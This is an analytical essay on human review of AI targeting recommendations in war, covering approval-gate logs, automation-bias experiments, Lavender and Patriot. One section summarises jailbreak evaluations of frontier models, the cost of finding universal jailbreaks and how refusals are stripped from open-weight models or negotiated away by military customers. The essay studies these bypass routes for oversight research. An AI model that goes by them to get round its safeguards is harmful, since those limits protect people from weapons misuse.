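The gate's records can distinguish the three staffs, which the model could not. If the exercise runs on a training copy of the software, its signatures never reach a real weapon. The careful staff's record might show ten signatures over an hour and a half, with the imagery opened before each. The careless staff's record would show ten signatures in twelve seconds, or one signature for the whole list if the software allows batch approval. Whether it does matters a lot, because one signature for ten sites cannot show whether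 anyone considered each one.

The software's record of when an officer opened and signed a target nomination is much better at exposing a missing review than at confirming a real one. At about 240 words a minute, a 600-word justification takes two and a half minutes to read, so an officer who opened it for the first time and signed after eight seconds did not read it. If the nomination was open for ten minutes, the officer may have studied it or may have been on the telephone. The software can record that a window was open and a key was pressed, but not whether the officer was paying attention.

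A quick signature can follow a careful review. A commander may approve a target in seconds because three analysts spent the morning on it and briefed the commander aloud. An inspector who looked only at the commander's signature would wrongly conclude that the review was careless. The analysts need their own sign-off steps, so that the record covers the people who are supposed to do the checking.

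A stricter restriction could lock the signature button until the officer has opened a second source. This would prevent the most careless approvals, and an officer who has the source on screen may notice something in it. But a tired officer can open the source and close it again, and the log will look the same as it would after a proper review. The more the military judges officers by these logs, the less it will learn from them about how officers work.

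An inspector can learn more from a record of many decisions. In the earlier illustration, 1% of nominations are wrong and a good reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so that reviewer should reject about nine in 1,000 nominations. If each nomination is independent of the others, the chance of a good reviewer rejecting none is 0.991 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 8,000. A reviewer with no rejections after 1,000 nominations is then almost certainly not reviewing well. This conclusion depends on the assumed 1% error rate, and no public source gives the error rate of Maven's nominations. If the software made one error in 10,000, a perfect reviewer would usually reject nothing in 1,000. An inspector would need an independent estimate of the error rate before drawing any conclusion from the number of rejections.

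Johns and colleagues propose a gate that does depend on content. A separate program would compare a model's output with military doctrine, flag anything doubtful and require a human decision before it went further. This could help reviewers spend their limited time on the worst cases. The paper's results give some reason for caution, because the models tested were fairly reliable at identifying facts in a scenario but worse at weighing competing values or judging proportionality under uncertainty, which is where a commander would most want a warning. Officers might also take the absence of a flag to mean that somebody had already checked. The program could require a person to decide, but, like the model it supervised, it could not determine from the text whether that person had looked at the evidence.

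A supplier could in principle connect the two kinds of control. Each time an officer finished with a list, the targeting software could send the model's server a record of the time spent and the sources opened. The server could withhold the next list until that record arrived. The model would then receive different inputs from the careful and careless staffs, and Amodei's objection would be much weaker. This is technically possible even on an isolated network.

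The supplier would still rely on records its customer produced. The Pentagon and Palantir control the software that would measure review time and control which accounts may sign and whether a commander can bypass the gate in an emergency. The Pentagon would also have to accept a model that stops working when its officers hurry. That condition would be stricter than the law, so the Pentagon's any-lawful-use language would exclude it. The Pentagon could build the same connection itself without asking any supplier.

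## Do the restrictions hold when the user wants them gone?

A model's restrictions can't detect whether anyone has checked a target list, but they can respond to what a request is about. How useful this is depends on whether the restrictions hold when a user wants an answer the supplier has forbidden. Government evaluators and research groups have tested this many times, nearly always treating the user as an outsider trying to get past the supplier's restrictions. A defence ministry, by contrast, is the supplier's customer and often runs the computers the model is on.

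### What outsiders can get past

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI safeguards by posing as an attacker and trying to extract answers that break the supplier's policies. A jailbreak is a way past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, but does not say how many it tried to jailbreak.

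The effort needed to get past the restrictions has risen sharply for some models. An expert needed ten minutes to get one leading system to reliably answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. This ratio probably overstates the difference a little, because the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while for the seven-hour attack the expert had to find a new one. Still, seven hours of a specialist's time is a real obstacle, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

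Safeguards on other subjects are weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, put the time needed to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not necessarily more resistant. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The institute thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its maker puts into them.

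An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reached a similar view. Its update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) says that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) adds that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high.

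The best defences now look stronger than that. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests by the nonprofit FAR.AI on four models, covering chemical, biological and cyber misuse. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker with its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI did not try every known attack, so an expert might do better against all four models. xAI and Google, which make the two weaker models, have both agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

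In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and about a 95% chance against Neon. The real chances are probably lower, because an approach that has failed once will often fail again, and a supplier that watches its traffic may close the account long before the fiftieth try.

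*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation of 30 November for pausing the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Four months earlier, one of its models had resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks. Both can be true, because a filter that lets through one request in a thousand matters more when the answer is more dangerous.

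The pause also shows how much a supplier can do while it still holds the model. The essay that announced it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. This fairly describes a model on Anthropic's own servers, but it is less accurate for a copy on a classified military network, where the customer decides which filters stay on.

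### Why an army is a different kind of user

In most of these tests, the supplier runs the model and the tester has roughly the same access as a paying user. When an attack succeeds, the supplier wants to fix the fault and can do so the same day.

A defence ministry seldom needs to attack a model's safeguards, because it can ask the developer to loosen them. Reuters reported, according to CGTN (2026), that the Pentagon had been pressing companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to offer their tools on classified networks without the standard restrictions on users. Google's April contract obliges it to help loosen filters on request, and testing the public version of Gemini will not reveal the change. FAR.AI's $14,000 is also a trivial sum for the Pentagon, whose prototype deals were worth up to $200 million each.

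A custom version is acceptable in itself. A bomb disposal team, for example, needs a model that will discuss explosives. But a customer who negotiates the removal of mistaken refusals can also win the removal of refusals that the supplier intended as limits. Which refusals remain depends on how much each side needs the deal.

The institute's point about effort is a problem for those who want suppliers to enforce limits on armies. Companies have spent heavily on filters for biological misuse, which block answers that almost none of their customers want. A military customer, however, is paying for fewer refusals, so the supplier's engineers will tend to work on removing them.

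Safeguards are also hard to build for targeting. The AI Security Institute suggests that they are easier to build against misuse that has little in common with harmless work, but ranking missile sites is ordinary military staff work. The evaluators' published results mostly concern biological, chemical and cyber misuse. If somebody ran the same tests on requests for target lists, bypassing the safeguards would probably take closer to ten minutes than to seven hours.

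### Changing the model

A ministry can look for another supplier if its current one refuses to lift a restriction. Kane and Chaudhry describe how the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight in a single day in May. Tom's Hardware reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called avoiding dependence on a single vendor a priority. That is sensible procurement whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits, but it means that one supplier's limits can no longer prevent a use if another supplier will agree to it.

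If each of the eight had an 80% chance of holding to a particular limit, independently of the rest, the chance that all eight would hold would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. The true figure could be higher or lower. Some of the eight are chip makers or cloud companies and may not offer a real substitute for a leading model, which would leave fewer ways round the limit. On the other hand, the suppliers' decisions are not independent, because all of them watched what happened to Anthropic.

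Switching models takes time and effort, which gives a restriction some force for a while, as the six-month phase-out of Claude showed. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not increased its testing capacity, staff or legal support to match the larger roster. A reviewing officer who has learned where one model's summaries tend to go wrong also has to start again with the next.

Users can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, so there may be no supplier to ask about removing restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes fundamental limits on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard such models. According to the AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the maker cannot fix weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. Davies estimates that these models are about 15 times easier to compromise than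 closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed what developers publish about their safeguards and found very little on resistance to tampering. FitzGerald and colleagues removed most refusals from a model they held, raising its answer rate on the military questions in MIL-DEFLECT by 66.5 percentage points.

Leaving certain data out of a model's training might work even when the user wants the restrictions gone. The AI Security Institute reports early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning something dangerous this way. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen, a user could not unlock that knowledge. This would help little with targeting, because reading reports, comparing sites and writing a justification are general skills that a developer could not remove without ruining the model for everybody else.

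A user who switches to an open-weight model to avoid restrictions loses some quality, but the loss is shrinking. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, so the Pentagon is unlikely to put them in Maven, and American open-weight models may be further behind. Cyber skill is also only a rough guide to how well a model analyses intelligence. But if the gap is similar for targeting work, an army anywhere can now download a model about as good as the Claude that was reportedly suggesting targets in Iran in March, and no company can attach conditions to its use.

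### Whom a weak restriction still stops

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a safeguard can be useful even if some people get past it. Getting past it takes time or money, the attempts leave records, and most people never try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filters on requests and answers as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but acknowledges that some attacks get through. It also notes that monitoring helps developers cut off malicious users. These points apply much more to some users than to others.

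Restrictions in the model hold best against members of the public, who have ordinary accounts and no say in how the supplier sets its filters. Even safeguards that only delay these users are useful. The AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users being able to exploit it readily. Strong safeguards on the most capable models lengthen that period, giving governments more time to prepare.

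It also holds for individuals inside the armed forces. A targeting officer cannot retrain the model or renegotiate a contract, and neither can an intruder using the officer's stolen login, which is the danger that worries Mieke Eoyang. Either would face a filter much as a member of the public does, so the evaluators' tests fit the military case fairly well here. Each attempt to get a forbidden answer would also leave an entry in a log. This protection lasts only as long as the ministry wants the filter there and somebody reads the log. It does not stop an officer from signing a list without reading it, because the officer doesn't need to get around any restriction to do that.

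A smaller army or an armed group lacks the Pentagon's bargaining power, so a supplier can refuse it without losing much. It can then use the best open model, which is only months behind the best closed one on the institute's cyber tests.

For the Pentagon as an institution, getting past a restriction mostly means delay and legal trouble, and no defence ministry drops a supplier's limits casually. The record this leaves may be more useful for oversight than the obstacle itself. A ministry that wants a closed model with fewer refusals has to ask a company for it, usually in writing. That is how a draft clause on "minimal refusal rates" came to light, and how Emil Michael's emails to Amodei ended up in a court record. Members of Congress who have read such a clause can ask about it. If the Pentagon altered an open-weight model on its own servers, the only record would be whatever it chose to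 keep.

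## How often human reviewers catch the machine's errors

The case for leaving oversight to the chain of command depends on officers noticing when the software is wrong. Contracts don't show whether they do, and no armed force appears to have published the share of errors that its reviewers catch in real targeting. The evidence comes from experiments, many of them with people who have never worked in a targeting cell, and from Israeli intelligence officers who described using a system called Lavender in Gaza.

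### What reviewers' mistakes do to a target list

A reviewer can approve a wrong target or reject a sound one. In a hypothetical example, the software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. If reviewers catch half of the wrong targets and reject 5% of the 900 sound ones, they remove 50 wrong targets and 45 sound ones. Of the 905 that pass, 50 (5.5%) are wrong. If they catch only a fifth of the wrong targets and still reject 5% of the sound ones, 935 pass, and 80 of those (8.6%) are wrong.

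| Reviewers | Wrong targets removed | Sound targets removed | Approved | Wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Catch half the errors, reject 5% of sound targets | 50 | 45 | 905 | 50 (5.5%) |
| Catch a fifth of the errors, reject 5% of sound targets | 20 | 45 | 935 | 80 (8.6%) |
| Catch half the errors, reject 30% of sound targets | 50 | 270 | 680 | 50 (7.4%) |
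| Reject 95 targets at random | about 10 | about 85 | 905 | about 90 (10%) |

Reviewers who distrust the software in general and reject 30% of its sound nominations let through the same number of wrong targets as the team that rejects 5% of them, but lose more sound ones. The random team rejects 95 nominations, the same number as the team that catches half the errors, so an inspector who counted rejections would rate the two equally. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to find out which of the rejected targets were wrong.

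Reviewing 1,000 nominations takes 5.6 person-hours at 20 seconds each and 250 person-hours at 15 minutes each, which is an eight-hour shift for about 31 people. If 100 of the nominations are wrong and the longer check catches half of them instead of a fifth, the extra 244 hours prevent 30 wrong approvals, at about eight hours of work for each. That seems worthwhile to prevent a mistake that may kill a family, provided the headquarters has enough reviewers.

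The 10% error rate in this example is the one reported for Lavender. Maven's could be much lower or higher.

### Volunteers who deferred to a guessing robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found the highest rates of deference. Volunteers played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told the volunteers it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random.

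In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their answers in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 Americans recruited online reversed their answers in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

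How human the robot seemed made little difference. People still reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time with the version most like targeting software, which only displayed its verdict in a text box.

These numbers probably overstate how often a targeting officer would give way. By the time the robot disagreed, the symbol had disappeared, and the volunteers could check only their memory. An officer is in a similar position only when relying on Maven's summary without opening the imagery. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so some volunteers might have given way to anyone who contradicted them. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Volunteers gave way less often when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, which is mildly reassuring because the worst error in targeting is to be talked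 into a strike.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The human analyst changed more minds than the algorithm when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but fewer when it described the adviser as still in testing.

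People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Much of the gap between this and the robot experiment's far higher rates arises because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement. In a two-way choice with random advice, the adviser disagrees about half the time, so people gave way in roughly 46% of disagreements. Giving way was also often right, since half of the advice was correct.

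People with a modest background in AI changed their answer to match the algorithm 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. On this evidence, reviewers with some AI experience, such as those who have used a chatbot for a year and feel comfortable with it, are a greater concern than novices or experts.

### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the aircraft's features were visible enough to check, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. This weakens Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that the public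 could stand in for military staff because there was no reason to expect soldiers to do differently at telling aircraft apart.

Both percentages seem low partly because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right. In the study's statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, so the cadets' rate was still less than half the civilians'. The model adjusts for performance in practice rounds, but it cannot separate the effects of West Point's teaching from those of its admissions. The two surveys were also three years apart.

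The 8.3% figure counts only cadets who switched to the wrong answer. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake and kept it, so the cadets did not necessarily catch the other 91.7% of errors.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was much more common than excessive trust. Their counts don't support so strong a conclusion. The comparison uses 516 cadet rounds, almost equal to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets had AI advice (236 cadets with five rounds each, 44% of them with an AI adviser, gives 519). In about half of those, the AI would have agreed with the cadet's first answer. The study therefore seems to have counted cadets as rejecting the AI's advice even when their first answer was right, the AI agreed and they kept it.

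Better evidence of under-trust comes from Australia. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 officer cadets play a gunner covering a patrol with a remotely operated weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, and decided whether to shoot a stranger who appeared. Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software draws, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels measurably affected how well the cadets decided.

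In one set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. The study's figures appear to come from an ordinary logit model. If they do, cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, so in the simulation they shot most of the people with cameras. A label that correctly marked the stranger as unarmed made no clear difference. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, so some may have ignored them altogether. With fewer than 1,000 decisions in total, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

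The largest experiment on soldiers is the Israeli study *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). It tested 2,015 military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the study's three researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even against other evidence.

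This finding seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the screen shows. But the experiment measured how willing soldiers were to approve targets, not how well they caught errors. Soldiers who approve fewer of the software's targets across the board resemble the distrustful team in the table, who lose sound targets without stopping any more of the wrong ones. The effect of added detail is ambiguous for the same reason. Detail helps reviewers if it exposes a mistake, but if it only makes the software seem as trustworthy as a human officer, they will approve more wrong targets along with the sound ones. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

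Most other research on military personnel has collected their opinions. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that American service members were generally doubtful about teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment on trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and no participant described following the machine blindly.

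People can distrust a machine and follow it anyway. In the first robot experiment, students who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident afterwards (48.4%) than before (48.9%). An officer's stated scepticism is therefore weak evidence of whether that officer will follow the machine at the end of a long shift.

None of these experiments asked people to find the mistake in a language model's written argument. Aircraft shapes and labelled video are more like the yellow box around the missile launcher than the written case for striking it. The results from students and online volunteers are therefore a fair guide to how readily people defer when they cannot check an answer, but a poor guide to how many errors a trained officer would find when the evidence is available. The cadets did better than the public, but they were also doing quick visual tasks in peacetime.

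### What is known about Lavender

The best-known account of human review in war is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked 37,000 of them as potential targets, according to Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI*. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, the army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

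According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the system had chosen a person or reading the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. Another, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, handled dozens of names a day this way and reported having "zero added-value as a human".

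The investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives two examples: people who had the same name as a Hamas member, and people who had inherited a member's phone number. A check that the target is male would catch a woman on the list, but it would miss every man listed because of his name or phone number, however carefully the officer performed it.

If the 10% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking all of them at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. These figures are illustrations, because nobody has published how many names officers approved or how many of those people the army attacked.

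The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, but said that the system's output is only advisory and that humans make the key targeting decisions. *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a news summary from Sumability, adds that the army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes. None of this directly contradicts the officers, because a 20-second check is still a human decision. The army could settle the matter by publishing how long its officers spent on each name.

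Later accounts focus more on the rules officers worked under than on the officers themselves. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence in an identification commanders chose to require. A former British officer with Israeli military contacts told The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that targeting officers were content with a probability of 80%, but that the threshold could fall to 60% for a valuable target and rise to 95% for a minor one.

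Such thresholds limit what any reviewer can do. If a score of 80% is accurate, one in five people with that score is the wrong person, and at 60% it is two in five. An officer who studies the file for an hour may find a reason to remove a name, but whoever set the threshold has already accepted the remaining errors. Georgia Tech (2026) therefore argues that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more to civilian deaths than automation bias did.

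Under the limits on civilian harm reported for the Gaza war, a strike on a correctly identified man could also kill far more civilians than a strike on a misidentified man who lives alone. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told NZ Herald that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, says the ratio rose in the Gaza war to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The army says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict.

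The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and the rebuttal relies on a reading of later reporting. In both accounts, the reviewer has little influence, either because nobody asked for more than a glance (the testimony) or because commanders had already decided which errors to accept (the rebuttal).

### Why reviewers miss errors

Lack of time is the most obvious reason reviewers miss the machine's errors. Critics at a Washington hearing on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments give this some support. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and gave people less time, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often. The effect is small, but the harder rounds differed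 only slightly from the easier ones, and an officer with 20 seconds cannot read most files at all.

Reviewers may also check less as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments in which half of the advice is wrong can't reproduce this effect, because participants never get used to a reliable tool. Better software would probably still be worth having. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 1% and its reviewers, now less alert, catch a fifth of the errors instead of half. Of 1,000 nominations, 8 wrong ones would get through instead of 50. That is about a sixth as many, although the software would make only a tenth as many errors.

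Extra reviewers help only if they have different evidence. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors independently would miss 25 of the 100 in the example. If both read the same entry and overlook the same errors, they would miss 50. Keating notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that outdated data was the likely cause of the Minab school strike, which killed more than 150 people.

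The software also affects what reviewers can compare. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when the AI highlights one building on a crowded screen. The commander can still reject that building, but the system has already selected which options to highlight, and a commander who never sees the alternatives cannot judge whether this was the best of them.

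A confident explanation can hide how little evidence supports it. Keating describes a CNN report from September about an American plan to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. The ship was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to pass on their doubts, but that "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

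Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, but the known facts do not establish that, because how the analyst used the AI is not public. The episode is also one of the few known cases in which someone caught the error. Learning who caught it, and what they looked at that the analyst had not, would be more useful than another survey of officers' attitudes.

Finally, rejecting a target is harder for the reviewer than approving it. An officer who approves can move on to the next name, while one who refuses has to find a reason, write it down and perhaps defend it to a commander who wants the list. Approving also lets the officer share the blame with the machine. Dobos and colleagues call the relief people get from handing a hard decision to a machine "moral buffering". One officer who used Lavender, and who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, described this relief: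 "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

The volunteers in the robot experiments faced much less of this pressure. Each person in the online group was paid $4.50 whether or not they agreed with the robot, and they had no superior to answer to. Officers are better trained than those volunteers and often have better evidence, but they have more reasons to agree with the machine.

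## What training and process design change

Armed forces can change much of what pushes officers to agree with the machine, but hardly anyone has measured how much this improves review in a working headquarters. The most useful case comes from air defence, where two American services ran similar automation in different ways.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis use radar to find incoming aircraft and missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services set them up. Both systems offer much the same settings. Operators can identify each radar track by hand, let the system identify and rank threats while they decide whether to fire, or let it fire by itself while they watch and can halt the engagement.

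Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to react. Crews trained with rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave them another reason to trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of engagements had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

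The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify contacts, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was running automatically. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might well be faulty, and told crews to get as many other air units as possible to look at the contact. If time ran out, crews had to assume the contact was an enemy.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the 11 targets they shot down were friendly aircraft. That fits the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's finding that 18% of engagements involved friendly aircraft.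 The laboratory studied the crews' performance at the request of the general in charge of Army air and missile defence.

In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode. The software mislabelled an aircraft, and an operator with the authority to refuse confirmed the engagement. This makes Patriot a closer precedent for Maven than it first appears. One researcher quoted in the Georgetown study concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

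Aegis had its own disaster in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of an attack that weekend, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They would have made a better decision by relying on the Aegis data.

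The comparison shows that military services can develop very different habits with similar technology, and that relying on people does not guarantee safety. It cannot show which approach leads to fewer mistakes. Two of the 11 engagements were of friendly aircraft, which is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%, and the Aegis case is a single event that happened 15 years earlier, at sea, against a different threat.

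Doctrine and training were also only part of the cause. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance. In passages quoted by MIT Technology Review, it found that the friend-or-foe system "performed very poorly" and that batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, but operators can't check how the system has labelled an aircraft without a second source of information. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Patriot and Vincennes accidents to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. If that is right, better training alone would not have saved the three aircrew.

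### What training can change

Teaching officers only a little about AI may backfire, since the people who followed the algorithm most in Horowitz and Kahn's survey had a modest background in AI. Respondents received no training as part of the survey, so it cannot show that a short course causes overconfidence, but the result is a reason to care how deep a course goes. People who know a product well can also rely on it too much. Tesla's president tested Autopilot shortly before the first fatal American crash involving the system, and admitted to missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

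Practice with the machine's mistakes looks more promising. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though the researchers warned that this might not remove the risk completely. The experiment was small and was not military, but an instructor could apply the method to military training by using nominations that later proved wrong, such as one based on an old map or one that confused two people with the same name.

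Reviewers also need to keep the skills that the software replaces. When ice blocked sensors on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled an aircraft whose automation normally made stalls very rare. Critics argued that Airbus's protective design had left pilots too dependent on it. Analysts who see only Maven's combined picture could lose the ability to work from the separate feeds. A targeting cell could guard against this by running some exercises with the software switched off. Hegseth's January memo discourages that by threatening the budgets of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI". An Army psychologist who had followed Patriot since the late 1970s found the human side of automation often the hardest to resolve, according to recollections published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank.

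Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita want organisations to set qualification standards for users and to make them requalify when the technology changes. Aviation already does something similar, and pilots usually stick to one type of aircraft because retraining is expensive. Car makers do not, so a driver can receive new self-driving functions overnight with only a written note. If Maven required such a qualification, an officer could sign nominations only after showing that they can find the current model's errors. A day of requalification for all of Maven's estimated 80,000 users would take about 350 working years each time the model changed. Requalifying only the people who validate or approve targets would take far less time.

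The present requirements are looser. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to train the operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Maven is neither. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, ordered an "AI for National Security Curriculum" by 3 October, covering what current AI can do, its limitations and the rules for using it. It does not require users to pass a test. Britain's defence ministry has had a principle since 2022 that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, but the principle does not set a test either. No allied force appears to have published a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

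### Changing the review itself

Tired officers who want to clear the queue may not follow their training. Changes to the procedure may have a longer-lasting effect, because they still work when officers have forgotten the course.

The Navy's instruction to get other units onto a contact was an early way of checking it against separate evidence, and the isolated Patriot batteries show the danger of having no such check. For the missile launcher beside the warehouse, an analyst in another building could receive only the coordinates and recent imagery, without Maven's label or summary, and report what is there. This takes time and a second source, which a commander may not have for a target that has just appeared.

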